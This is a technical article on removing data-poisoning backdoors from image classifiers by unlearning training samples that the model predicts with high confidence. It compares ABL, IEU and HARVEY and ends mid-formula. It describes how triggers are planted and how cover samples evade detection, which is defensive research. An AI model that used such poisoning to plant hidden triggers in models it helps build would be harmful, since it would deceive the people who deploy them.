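# Removing a backdoor by unlearning the training samples a model predicts with high probability

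## Backdoors from poisoned data, and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned rule that makes the model give an output an attacker has chosen whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so the backdoor is hard to notice. An attacker can plant one without modifying the model directly, by adding altered examples to the data someone else trains it on. Security researchers call this data poisoning and have studied it most closely in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

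One family of defences uses the model's own predictions to find poisoned examples. Models tend to learn these faster than ordinary ones, so the defender selects the training examples that the model already predicts with high probability and trains the model to forget them.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The standard form of the attack comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) in *BadNets*. They copied stop-sign images from a set of US traffic photographs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained a sign detector on the original and altered images. The detector then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean data. A buyer who tests such a detector on held-out photographs won't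 notice the backdoor, because none of those photographs shows the square.

In that scenario the attacker is the contractor who trains the model, and can change anything about the training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with much less access. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set, and can only add a few samples. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 gave a face-recognition system a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

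CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, divided equally among ten classes such as aeroplanes, frogs and ships. Suppose an attacker picks 5,000 of the training images at random, stamps a small patch in the corner of each, and labels them all "aeroplane". About 500 of them already had that label, so about 4,500 labels change. The training set now has about 9,500 images labelled "aeroplane", of which 5,000 have the patch. A model that learns "patch means aeroplane" can predict the labels of all 5,000 without using anything else in the images.

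Each of the 5,000 images is a poisoned sample, "aeroplane" is the target class, and the poisoning rate is 10%. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of attack on CIFAR-10 at the same rate. The resulting model sent every triggered test image to the target class. It classified 85.43% of clean test images correctly, against 89.12% for the same network trained on clean data. A defender who has never had a clean version of the data doesn't have that second figure for comparison. Four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues compared still succeeded nearly every time at a poisoning rate of only 0.5%, or 250 images.

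The attack in the example is a dirty-label attack, because it changes labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. The size of the target class limits how many pictures the attacker can poison. CIFAR-10's training set has only 5,000 aeroplanes, so a clean-label attacker targeting that class would have to alter all of them to reach a poisoning rate of 10%. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) tested a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 that poisoned half of the target class, or 5% of the training set.

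Seven attacks recur in the research on these defences. They differ mainly in the trigger.

| Attack | Trigger | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small fixed patch, such as a white square in the corner | Changed |
| Blend | A second picture or random noise, mixed faintly into the whole image | Changed |
| Trojan | A small patch whose pattern the attacker computes by optimisation | Changed |
| Dynamic (also IAB) | A pattern that a generator network makes afresh for each image | Changed |
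| WaNet | A slight warping of the image | Changed |
| SIG | A faint wave pattern (a sinusoidal signal) over the whole image | Correct |
| ISSBA | An invisible change, different for each image | Changed |

The same attack can have different success rates in different experiments. In *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay*, Li (2024) tested WaNet on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 72.81% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. Zhao and Wressnegger measured 99.92% with an older convolutional network and their own way of poisoning the data.

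### The measures

Two percentages describe a model that may have a backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. It is better to exclude images that already belong to the target class, as Zhao and Wressnegger do, because even a clean model would classify an aeroplane with the trigger as an aeroplane. On CIFAR-10, that leaves 9,000 test images. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. A defence has to lower ASR and keep CA high. Neither figure means much alone, since a useless model that assigns every input to the same non-target class has an ASR of zero.

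Defenders select suspect samples by prediction probability, which is the probability that a classifier gives to one class for an image. Some researchers use the probability of the sample's given label, meaning its label in the training set, whether or not it is correct. Others use the probability of the class the model finds most likely. If a model gives 0.97 to "aeroplane" for a patched frog labelled "aeroplane", both values are 0.97. If it mistakes a clean, correctly labelled lorry for a car, the most likely class, "car", might get 0.90 and the given label, "lorry", only 0.05. Li selects by the probability of the most likely class. Li and colleagues select by the loss on the given label, which carries the same information as that label's probability.

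Loss measures how badly a prediction fits the label. The usual version, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label, so a low loss means a high probability. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training makes many small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, each in a direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Unlearning changes the weights to remove what the model learned from certain samples. Most methods do this by gradient ascent, which reverses the training procedure to raise the loss on those samples.

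The samples that a defender selects for this treatment form the unlearn set. Four measures describe how good a selection is, with "positive" standing for "poisoned":

- Precision is the share of selected samples that really are poisoned.
- Recall is the share of all poisoned samples that the defender selected.
- The false negative rate is the share of poisoned samples that the defender missed, so it is 100% minus recall.
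- The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that the defender selected by mistake.

Two invented selections from the CIFAR-10 example, with its 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images, show how far these can diverge.

| Selection | Precision | Recall | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images, all poisoned | 100% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 6,750 images, of which 4,500 poisoned | 67% | 90% | 10% | 5% |

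Clean images outnumber poisoned ones nine to one, so even with a false positive rate of 5%, a defender would wrongly flag 2,250 of the 45,000 clean images, a third of the larger unlearn set.

### Three positions a defender can be in

What a defender can do depends on what he or she holds.

*Control of training on untrusted data.* In the setting Li and colleagues assume, the defender has a dataset from outside and has not yet trained a model on it. The defender fully controls the training process but does not know how many samples are poisoned or which ones. They have in mind companies, research institutes and government agencies that train their own models on data from elsewhere, as well as cloud services that train models for customers. The selection method comes from this setting, where the defender can stop at any epoch, look at the loss of every sample, and change the rest of the run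 based on those losses.

A defender may have both the finished model and its training data. For example, a company might learn a year after deploying a classifier that one of its data suppliers was compromised. It can still run every training image through the model and read off the probabilities, but it can observe the early epochs only by training again. The data also helps only if the backdoor came from the data. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who poison the training set from attackers who also interfere with the training procedure or who alter the finished weights directly. If someone has edited the weights, the training set may contain no poisoned samples.

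*A finished model without its training data.* Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository is in this position. Gu and colleagues tested a case in which a user downloads their backdoored detector of US signs and retrains its last layers for Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived, and the retrained model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. Without training samples to score, the defender must obtain triggered examples in some other way or do without them. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) includes a setting where the defender has the model's weights and a small "forget set" that contains the true trigger, which generously assumes that somebody has already identified the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) includes a defender who has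 the real poisoned samples, with their original labels restored, only as an idealised case for comparison.

These positions also explain why the term post-hoc is ambiguous. Post-hoc unlearning takes place after the model has learned the backdoor, which can mean late in the defender's own training run or after training has finished. In Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the method of Li and colleagues, the defender sets the suspected samples aside after 20 of 100 epochs and unlearns them in the last 20. The model has the backdoor by then, but the defender also has a record of how the model learned each sample. A defender who starts with a finished model may have no such record.

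Descriptions of ABL differ accordingly. Li describes it as a method that isolates poisoned data and unlearns it after training, while *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists it among the training-stage defences. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who sees only "after training" could easily mistake ABL's results for evidence about downloaded models, when they come from runs that the defender controlled from the first epoch.

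### The procedure, and the obvious alternative

The defender first scores every training sample using the prediction probabilities of a scoring model, which may be the model being defended or a separate one used only for scoring. A cut-off then determines which samples go into the unlearn set. It can be a fixed probability, such as 0.95, with every sample above it treated as suspect, or a fixed fraction of the data, such as the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. The defender then unlearns the selected samples, usually by gradient ascent, while preserving or restoring the model's accuracy on the rest. Finally, the defender checks that the backdoor is gone and the model still works. This check is harder outside the laboratory because the defender does not know the trigger and so cannot simply measure the attack success rate (ASR).

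A simpler approach, which Zhao and Wressnegger take, is to delete the suspected samples and train a new model on the rest. A model that never trains on a patched image cannot learn to respond to the patch, and the defender does not have to decide how far to take unlearning. But this approach requires a complete new training run and, above all, very high recall. If the defender deletes the larger selection in the table above, 43,250 images remain, and 500 of them still carry the patch, a poisoning rate of about 1.2%. Most of the attacks that Li and colleagues compared still worked almost perfectly at less than half that rate.

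In principle, unlearning poisoned samples needs lower recall than deleting them. All the poisoned samples teach the same link between patch and label, so raising the loss on a few hundred of them may break the link even if the defender missed thousands of others. But unlearning needs higher precision. If the defender deletes a clean frog image by mistake, the model still has thousands of others to learn from, but unlearning that image trains the model not to recognise frogs.

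## Scoring the training samples

The defender has to give every training sample a score that is high for poisoned samples and low for clean ones, without knowing what the trigger looks like. Prediction probabilities can serve as that score because a network learns poisoned samples sooner than clean ones, so for part of training it predicts the poisoned samples with higher probability.

### Why poisoned samples are easy to learn

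In the CIFAR-10 example, a network can fit all 5,000 patched images with one rule about a few pixels. To fit the clean images labelled "frog", however, it has to learn what frogs of different colours, sizes and poses have in common, and some of these images are ambiguous enough to take many epochs.

While developing ABL, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with each of nine attacks in turn and trained a small convolutional network, WideResNet-16-1, in the ordinary way. They plotted the average loss separately for the poisoned and clean samples. Under all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones in the first few epochs.

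| Attack | Average loss on poisoned samples after two epochs | ASR without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Trojan, Blend, Dynamic | Almost zero | 100% |
| CL (clean-label, with a patch and added noise) | Almost zero | 99.83% |
| DFST (the trigger is an image style) | Almost zero | 99.76% |
| SIG | Not yet near zero | 99.46% |
| LBA (Latent Backdoor Attack) | Not yet near zero | 99.13% |
| FC (Feature Collision) | Not yet near zero | 88.52% |

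In FC and LBA, the attacker optimises the poisoned images for their effect on the network's internal representation, which seems to slow learning.

Li and colleagues conclude from these results that the network learns stronger attacks faster. They argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because an attack with a hard-to-learn trigger will either fail often or need many more poisoned samples, which are easier to notice. The argument is plausible, but the nine attacks support it only weakly. Eight of them succeeded more than 99% of the time, so FC is the only clearly weaker one, and SIG and LBA worked almost perfectly even though the network learned them more slowly. There is better evidence that learning speed is linked to the poisoning rate. When they ran BadNets at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster at each higher rate.

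The curves also show only average losses. Some poisoned samples keep a high loss even when the average is near zero, and a defender who looks for low losses will miss them. Li and colleagues found that the Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned samples, so they did not simply delete the low-loss samples and carry on training.

### Loss, the label's probability and the highest probability

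In symbols, the cross-entropy loss on an image x with the given label y is

loss = −ln p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to that label.

Sorting the training set from lowest to highest loss gives the same order as sorting it from highest to lowest probability of the given label. A defender who selects the 1% of images with the lowest loss therefore gets the same images as one who selects the 1% to whose labels the model assigns the highest probability. A cut-off on one scale also converts to the other, so a loss below 0.05 means a probability above about 0.95.

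Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, scores samples with reverse cross-entropy. For a sample with one given label, this loss equals C × (1 − p(y|x)), where C is a positive constant. Both this loss and ordinary cross-entropy fall as p(y|x) rises, so they rank samples identically. They differ only in scale, since reverse cross-entropy runs from 0 to C and ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit. When Zhao and Wressnegger used ordinary cross-entropy instead, the clean accuracy of the final model fell from 93.34% to 89.85% under BadNets and from 93.56% to 84.07% under WaNet. They attribute the drop to the choice of loss, but the cut-off they used in this comparison probably explains more of it. They set it at a cross-entropy of 5.0, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.7%, so a defender would treat many clean images as poisoned.

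Another score, the maximum class probability, is the probability of the most likely class, regardless of the label. Li uses it in Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning (IEU), a defence for vision transformers. The maximum class probability is never lower than the given label's probability, and the two are equal whenever the given label's probability is above one half. At a cut-off of 0.95, it therefore selects every image that the given-label score would select, plus any image that the model confidently assigns to another class.

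Two kinds of images have a high maximum class probability but a low given-label probability. Some are clean images that the model confidently misclassifies, such as a lorry mistaken for a car. Others are dirty-label poisoned images whose trigger the model has not yet learned. For example, the model might assign 0.97 to "frog" for a patched frog labelled "aeroplane", because the frog is easy to recognise with or without the patch. The given-label probability therefore tracks more closely what the model has learned from the labels. The practical advantage of the maximum class probability is that the defender can compute it for images without labels.

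### When to score

How well either score works depends on the stage of training. At the start, an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, so poisoned and clean samples look alike. The network then learns to predict the poisoned samples with higher probability than the clean ones, but this gap later narrows. Li and colleagues found that after about epoch 20 many clean samples also had a low loss, which made selection by loss very inaccurate. Their experiment plotted separate loss curves for poisoned and clean samples, but a defender has only one list of 50,000 losses and can't see this change without already knowing which samples are poisoned.

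To keep the two groups apart for longer, Li and colleagues changed the loss function used in early training. They call the technique local gradient ascent (LGA). It replaces the ordinary loss on each sample with

LGA loss = sign(loss − γ) × loss, with γ = 0.5.

The sign is +1 when the loss is above γ and −1 when it is below. In each update, training works as follows:

1. The network predicts the sample's class, and the training program computes the cross-entropy loss on the given label.
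2. If the loss is above 0.5, meaning that the label's probability is below about 0.61, the update lowers the loss as usual.
3. If the loss is below 0.5, the minus sign reverses the update and raises the loss again.

When the network gives a clean image of a lorry a 0.40 probability of being "lorry", the loss is 0.92 and training continues to lower it. Once the probability reaches 0.75, the loss is 0.29 and the next update pushes the loss back up. The losses of clean samples therefore hover around 0.5 and never settle near zero. According to Li and colleagues, the losses of poisoned samples fall so quickly that they escape this constraint. The formula alone doesn't explain why, since it pushes the loss of a poisoned sample back up in the same way, so the case for LGA rests on their experimental results.

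They trained networks on three datasets, each with 10% of its samples poisoned by BadNets, and selected the 1% of samples with the lowest loss at the end of epoch 20. GTSRB is a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, and the ImageNet subset has 12 classes of larger photographs.

| Dataset | Precision with ordinary training | Precision with LGA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
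| GTSRB | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 21% | 100% |

A random selection would have a precision of 10%, so on two of the three datasets the ordinary loss was only modestly better than chance. On CIFAR-10, about 130 of the 500 images selected without LGA were poisoned, compared with all 500 of those selected with it. These figures are for a single attack, BadNets, which is among the easiest to learn. Ordinary training can also do better. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned CIFAR-10 with Blend and trained a larger network (ResNet-18) without LGA. Most of the samples with a low loss were poisoned, although some clean samples had losses just as low.

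Researchers disagree somewhat about how carefully a defender must choose γ. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice is flexible because precision stayed at 100% when they raised γ to 1.0 and 1.5, although training became less stable at 1.5. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the best value depends on the attack, because networks learn different triggers at different speeds. If γ is too low, ABL does not suppress the backdoor well, and if it is too high, the network learns less from clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABL with six values between 0 and 0.5 and reported the best result, but a real defender could not choose γ this way without knowing the trigger.

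A technique called flooding does nearly the same thing as LGA. It was originally proposed to prevent overfitting, where a network memorises its training data and does worse on new inputs. Flooding replaces the loss with |loss − b| + b, where b is a chosen level, so training lowers the loss when it is above b and raises it when it is below. If b equals γ and both formulas are applied to individual samples, the two methods make identical updates. Li and colleagues got similar results from both against four attacks on CIFAR-10, with LGA doing slightly better on Blend and Dynamic.

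They had less success with label smoothing, another common way to make a network less overconfident. It lowers the target for the given label from 100% to, for example, roughly 80%. They trained networks this way and selected the samples with the highest confidence, but the defence did much worse against Dynamic, Trojan and Blend. They suggest this was because the clean and poisoned samples probably had similar confidence distributions. Label smoothing pulls the confidence of every well-learned sample towards the same maximum, which removes the differences used to rank them. High probabilities are therefore a useful score only if the scoring model's training preserves those differences, which also matters for finished models.

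### A model too simple to learn the real task

In ABL the defended model is also the scoring model, so it has to learn the backdoor before the defender can find the poisoned samples. The defender can avoid this by letting a separate model learn the backdoor, scoring the data with it, and then discarding that model.

Li's scoring model in IEU is a very small vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them in a stack of layers, but this one has a single layer, copied from a network already trained on other images. The defender trains it on the untrusted data for ten epochs with the ordinary loss, without randomly cropping or recolouring the images, since that could disturb the trigger. The idea of using a small model comes from research on shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on any simple cue that predicts the label. A one-layer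 model has enough capacity to learn that a trigger patch predicts the label "aeroplane", but too little to learn much about what aeroplanes look like.

On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch and a 10% poisoning rate, Li classed images as suspect if the small scoring model gave any class a probability above 0.95. The false negative rate was 5.30% and the false positive rate 5.62%, so the model found about 4,735 of the 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 2,530 clean ones, a precision of roughly 65%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and is much harder, the false positive rate was only 0.21%, but the model missed 11.97% of the poisoned images. A harder dataset helps this method because the model learns fewer of the clean images.

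The scoring model has to stay small. With the same cut-off, adding a second layer to it reduced the clean accuracy of the defended CIFAR-10 model from 98.19% to 56.09%, and adding a third reduced it to 18.04%. The deeper scoring models also assigned high probabilities to many clean images, which IEU then unlearned. A stricter cut-off restored most of the accuracy, but Li chose it after inspecting the scores on poisoned training data. Even a one-layer model can be too large for an easy dataset such as GTSRB, where clean and poisoned scores overlap.

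LGA and flooding do not improve this small model. When Li added either one on CIFAR-10, the scoring model missed 99.98% of the BadNets samples. The cut-off is probably part of the reason. Li set γ to 1.5, which corresponds to a given-label probability of about 0.22. If the constraint holds a poisoned sample near that level, the sample can't reach the 0.95 needed for selection, even if it still ranks above the clean ones. The test shows that LGA works poorly with a high fixed cut-off, but not whether LGA would damage the ranking itself.

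### A model trained towards the backdoor

HARVEY takes the opposite approach to a small model. Zhao and Wressnegger train a full-sized network, which they call the reference model, to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible and the real task as little as possible. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. Mark the half of the samples with the highest given-label probabilities as suspects, and discard the model.
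2. Start a new reference model and train it on the suspects for ten epochs. This step uses LGA with γ set to only 0.01, to stop the model from fitting the clean images among the suspects too closely.
3. Unlearn the samples that are not suspects for one epoch by gradient ascent, using only those that the reference model still classifies correctly.
4. Score the whole dataset again with the reference model. Divide it at half the maximum reverse cross-entropy, which corresponds to a given-label probability of 0.5, to obtain a new group of suspects. Keep the half of this group with the highest probabilities for the next round of training, plus a few samples from any class that would otherwise be nearly absent.
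5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 20 rounds.

Each round makes poisoned samples easier to identify in the next. If all 5,000 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 example fall into the first group of 25,000 suspects, their share doubles from 10% to 20%, and a network learns a backdoor faster when the share is higher. Unlearning the other half takes away the model's ability to recognise ordinary images, so fewer clean samples get a high score. When Zhao and Wressnegger left out the unlearning, the reference model was worse at separating poisoned from clean samples, and the final model's clean accuracy fell from 93.34% to 86.69% under BadNets and from 93.11% to 80.92% under the Dynamic attack.

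Repeated training biases the reference model so strongly towards "aeroplane", the target class, that it also gives a high score to most clean aeroplanes, which have the same label as the poisoned images. To deal with this, Zhao and Wressnegger score the final suspects again with the reference model from the first round, which can still recognise some ordinary images. They return the suspects with low scores to the clean data.

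With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, HARVEY averaged 99.71% recall and 65.96% precision across six attacks. Under BadNets, it found every poisoned image but also flagged nearly 4,000 clean ones. That precision is good enough for Zhao and Wressnegger, who delete the flagged images. A defender who wanted to unlearn images instead would have to use only those with the highest scores.

Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, also strengthen the backdoor to find it, but they begin with clean samples. They observed that a model's predictions on poisoned samples are more resistant to small changes in the image, so they pick out a few samples whose predictions change easily and treat these as clean. They unlearn those samples, train the model again on the remaining data, and class a sample as poisoned if the resulting model predicts its given label and as clean if it does not. Only this last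 step uses probability, and it considers only which class is most probable.

### How general is faster learning?

Most later work on training-time defences starts from Li and colleagues' observation. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* calls faster loss reduction a key insight behind such defences, and names three methods from 2023 to 2025 that refine ABL. Repeating the claim does not test it, and Li and colleagues mention contrary evidence from a 2019 study, in which Yanyao Shen and Sujay Sanghavi found that networks were more accurate on clean samples early in training. Li and colleagues respond that the study covered only simple BadNets attacks. This is a weak answer, because their own network learned BadNets samples within two epochs.

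*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) accepts that the pattern typically holds for strong attacks, which have large triggers and high poisoning rates, but reports that it fails for weak ones. Li's results for IEU are consistent with this. When Li reduced the poisoning rate from 10% to 2%, the small scoring model missed 24.90% of BadNets samples, up from 5.30%.

The same paper reports that attackers can also remove the pattern with cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. If an attacker adds patched frogs labelled "frog" to the patched frogs labelled "aeroplane", the patch alone no longer predicts the label. The network has to learn a more complicated rule, so it no longer learns the poisoned samples sooner than the clean ones. This is a more serious problem for the defender than a low poisoning rate, because adding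 correctly labelled images is easy for an attacker.

Which samples the scoring model learns faster also depends on how it was trained before the labels were introduced. Zhao and Wressnegger describe a defence called DBD, in which the defender first trains a network on the images alone for 1,000 epochs, so that it represents visually similar images in similar ways. The defender then trains only the last layer on the labels, for ten epochs. In this stage the network learns the clean samples faster than the poisoned ones. It represents a patched frog much like other frogs, so the label "aeroplane" is difficult to fit. A defender who scored the samples with this network and selected those with the highest given-label probabilities would therefore collect mainly clean images.

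Earlier defences for language models suggest that triggers in text can also act as shortcuts, though this evidence is weaker and less direct than separate loss curves for poisoned and clean samples. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) describes one defence in which a shallow model learns only the trigger so that the main model doesn't have to. In another, an extra module attached to the network learns the backdoor, and the defender reduces the influence of poisoned samples on the rest of the network. Li partly based IEU on Denoised PoE, a text defence that uses a shallow model.

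*DUP* (2025) removes backdoors from language models by unlearning, but selects samples by how unusual their internal representations are rather than by loss or probability. It measures this with each sample's distance from typical representations and with spectral signatures, a technique that looks for samples that stand out along the main directions of variation. *DUP* worked well in tests on several architectures and types of attack. Spectral signatures have been less reliable on images. In Li and colleagues' comparison with ABL on CIFAR-10, the technique worked well against BadNets and Trojan but poorly against Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL, whose triggers are more complex or cover the whole image.

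## Choosing the cut-off

A score ranks the training samples, but the defender still has to decide where the unlearn set ends, without knowing how many samples are poisoned or whether any are. ABL uses a fixed fraction and puts the 1% of samples with the lowest loss in the unlearn set. IEU uses a fixed probability threshold and includes every sample with a maximum class probability above 0.95, so the size of its unlearn set can vary.

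### A fixed fraction of the data

A fixed fraction limits the quality of the selection before the defender has scored a single image. If r is the fraction selected and α is the poisoning rate, then even a perfect ranking gives at best

recall = r/α or 100%, whichever is smaller, and precision = α/r or 100%, whichever is smaller.

If the selected fraction r is 1% and the poisoning rate α is 10%, recall cannot exceed 10%, but precision can reach 100%. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that r is much smaller than α. They can accept the low recall because their form of unlearning needs only a small share of the poisoned samples.

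The assumption fails when the attacker poisons very few images. The lowest poisoning rate at which Li and colleagues report results for ABL is 1%, where a perfect selection would contain exactly the 500 poisoned images. ABL still worked at that rate, with an ASR of 3.01% against BadNets and 13.36% against Dynamic, its worst result among the six attacks. But most of the attacks they compared also succeed at 0.5%, where at least 250 of the 500 selected images must be clean.

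If the dataset contains no poison, ABL unlearns 500 clean images. Li and colleagues found that using ABL on unpoisoned data lowered clean accuracy from 89.12% to 88.41% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.87% to 96.41% on GTSRB. These are modest losses for a defender who doesn't know whether there has been an attack.

When Li and colleagues raised the fraction of training images they unlearned from 1% towards 20%, the ASR fell, but so did clean accuracy, because more clean images went into the unlearn set. They found that fractions below 5% worked reasonably well against all six attacks. DBD, a defence that first trains on images without labels, treats half the dataset as suspect, so at a poisoning rate of 10% its precision can't exceed 20%. Zhao and Wressnegger measured a precision of 19.95% under BadNets on GTSRB, where DBD caught every poisoned image along with about four clean images for each one.

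Even a small fraction can include clean images. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) reports that ABL can select them under WaNet and under Refool, an attack whose trigger looks like a reflection. ABL's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.1% and 82.7% under these two attacks, compared with 93.8% under BadNets.

Researchers still isolate a fixed fraction of samples. *TrojanTime* (2025), which studies backdoors in time-series classifiers, ranks samples by how strongly they activate the network's later layers and isolates the top 5%. In its experiments, 5% was sufficient at a poisoning rate of 10%, but a defender who doesn't know the rate can't tell whether 5% is safe.

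### A fixed probability

If the cut-off is a fixed probability, the unlearn set grows and shrinks with the amount of poison. But the defender has to assume that the model gives poisoned samples a probability above the cut-off and clean samples a probability below it, whatever the dataset, attack and poisoning rate.

Li compared the two rules using the same small scoring model on CIFAR-10. The fixed fraction was 10% in this test, not ABL's 1%, and the fixed probability was 0.95. Li reports false positive and false negative rates, and the precision follows from them:

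precision = α(1 − FNR) / [α(1 − FNR) + (1 − α)FPR],

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The table gives the results for all five poisoning rates that Li tested with a white BadNets patch, with the numbers of images selected out of 50,000.

| Poisoning rate | Probability above 0.95: poisoned / clean selected | Precision | Top 10%: poisoned / clean selected | Precision |
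|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (1,000 images) | 751 / 4,488 | 14% | 747 / 4,253 | 15% |
| 5% (2,500) | 1,929 / 2,693 | 42% | 1,949 / 3,050 | 39% |
| 10% (5,000) | 4,735 / 2,529 | 65% | 4,639 / 360 | 93% |
| 15% (7,500) | 6,731 / 2,588 | 72% | 4,988 / 13 | Over 99% |
| 20% (10,000) | 9,483 / 1,884 | 83% | 5,000 / 0 | 100% |

At a 20% poisoning rate, the fixed fraction misses half of the poisoned images, because it selects only 5,000 images and 10,000 are poisoned. Li considers this a serious fault, since IEU works best when the unlearn set contains nearly all the poisoned images. It would matter less for a method such as ABL, because all 5,000 selected images are poisoned. At a 10% poisoning rate, the fixed fraction gives the better selection, with almost the same recall and far fewer clean images, but only because it happens to equal the poisoning rate.

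Li argues that the poisoning rate does not much affect how well the fixed probability cut-off works. The results at a 2% rate do not support this. Precision was 14%, and IEU's clean accuracy was only 88.27%, compared with 98.19% at a 10% rate. The attack success rate was about 1% in both cases, so the defence still removed the backdoor at the 2% rate but damaged the model.

Precision is lower at 2% poisoning partly because there are fewer poisoned images to find, while a scoring model with the same error rates would raise about as many false alarms. If both error rates had stayed at their values at 10% poisoning, precision would have been about 26%. It fell further because the scoring model missed a larger share of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 9.16% of the clean ones, up from 5.62%.

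### How strict the probability should be

Li also tried cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.99. These are the results for the white BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, with the percentages of selected images converted to counts.

| Cut-off | Poisoned selected | Clean selected | Precision | ASR after IEU | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4,786 | 5,189 | 48% | 0.81% | 97.47% |
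| 0.95 | 4,750 | 2,529 | 65% | 0.96% | 98.19% |
| 0.99 | 4,635 | 248 | 95% | 1.27% | 98.09% |

The last two columns support Li's conclusion that the choice of cut-off makes little difference, but the selections are very different. Raising the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.99 removes about 115 poisoned images and almost 2,300 clean ones from the selection. This would be most useful at a low poisoning rate, where wrongly selected clean images outnumber poisoned ones, but Li compares cut-offs only at a 10% poisoning rate.

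The damage to accuracy may depend more on the share of wrongly selected clean images in the unlearn set than on their number. At a cut-off of 0.90, IEU unlearned about 5,200 clean images, 52% of the set, and still reached 97.47% accuracy. At a 2% poisoning rate, it unlearned fewer clean images, about 4,500, but they made up 86% of the set, and accuracy fell to 88.27%. Two results are not enough to establish this, but they suggest that a defender should check precision as well as the false positive rate.

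Small differences between cut-offs probably mean little. Under BATT, an attack whose trigger is a transformation of the whole image, the scoring model flagged 94.51% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images at a cut-off of 0.90 and 95.83% at 0.95. One set of scores couldn't produce this result, because every image above 0.95 is also above 0.90. Li presumably retrained the scoring model for each test, in which case differences of one or two percentage points are variation between runs.

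The best cut-off also depends on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 reduced the share of BadNets images found from 89.45% to 82.03%, while the false positive rate only fell from 0.48% to 0.01%. The lower cut-off is better there because few clean images score highly. On GTSRB, where the small model easily learns the clean images too, Li had to use 0.998 and change the scoring model's training. Even so, IEU failed against ISSBA on that dataset, with an ASR of 100%, and its average clean accuracy was 84.93%, about ten points below that of undefended models.

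The right cut-off also depends on the scoring model. Li recovered most of the clean accuracy lost to deeper scoring models by raising the cut-off from 0.95. On CIFAR-10 under BadNets, clean accuracy rose from 56.09% to 97.65% with two layers and a cut-off of 0.99, and from 18.04% to 92.79% with three layers and a cut-off of 0.998. A more capable scoring model needs a cut-off closer to 1, so a value such as 0.95 only makes sense for the scoring model and dataset it was chosen for.

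For unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, Li used a cut-off of 0.99 instead of the default 0.95, and the defended vision transformer reached 97.87% accuracy. IEU can therefore be nearly harmless on clean data at 0.99, but it might do more damage at the default.

No cut-off works well if the score ranks the samples badly. *RPP* (2026), which presents another detection method, compares existing methods on ten attacks. There, ABL found 86.4% of the BadNets samples with a false positive rate of 3.9%, but only 52.8% of the ISSBA samples. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it found 1.8% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean ones, so picking samples at random would have been more precise. ASSET, another existing method, found 92.1% of the Narcissus samples with a false positive rate of 4.3%.

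*RPP* also reports false positive rates for ABL that imply an unlearn set larger than ABL's usual 1% of the data. Its recall figures for ABL therefore apply to a wider cut-off, and a defender who uses the original setting should expect to select far fewer samples.

### HARVEY's cut-off at one half

Zhao and Wressnegger present HARVEY's cut-off as a threshold on a loss, but it is also a fixed probability. To compute ordinary cross-entropy, a program compares the model's probabilities p with a target q, which is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class:

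cross-entropy = −Σ q(k|x) ln p(k|x), summed over all classes k.

Reverse cross-entropy swaps p and q:

reverse cross-entropy = −Σ p(k|x) ln q(k|x).

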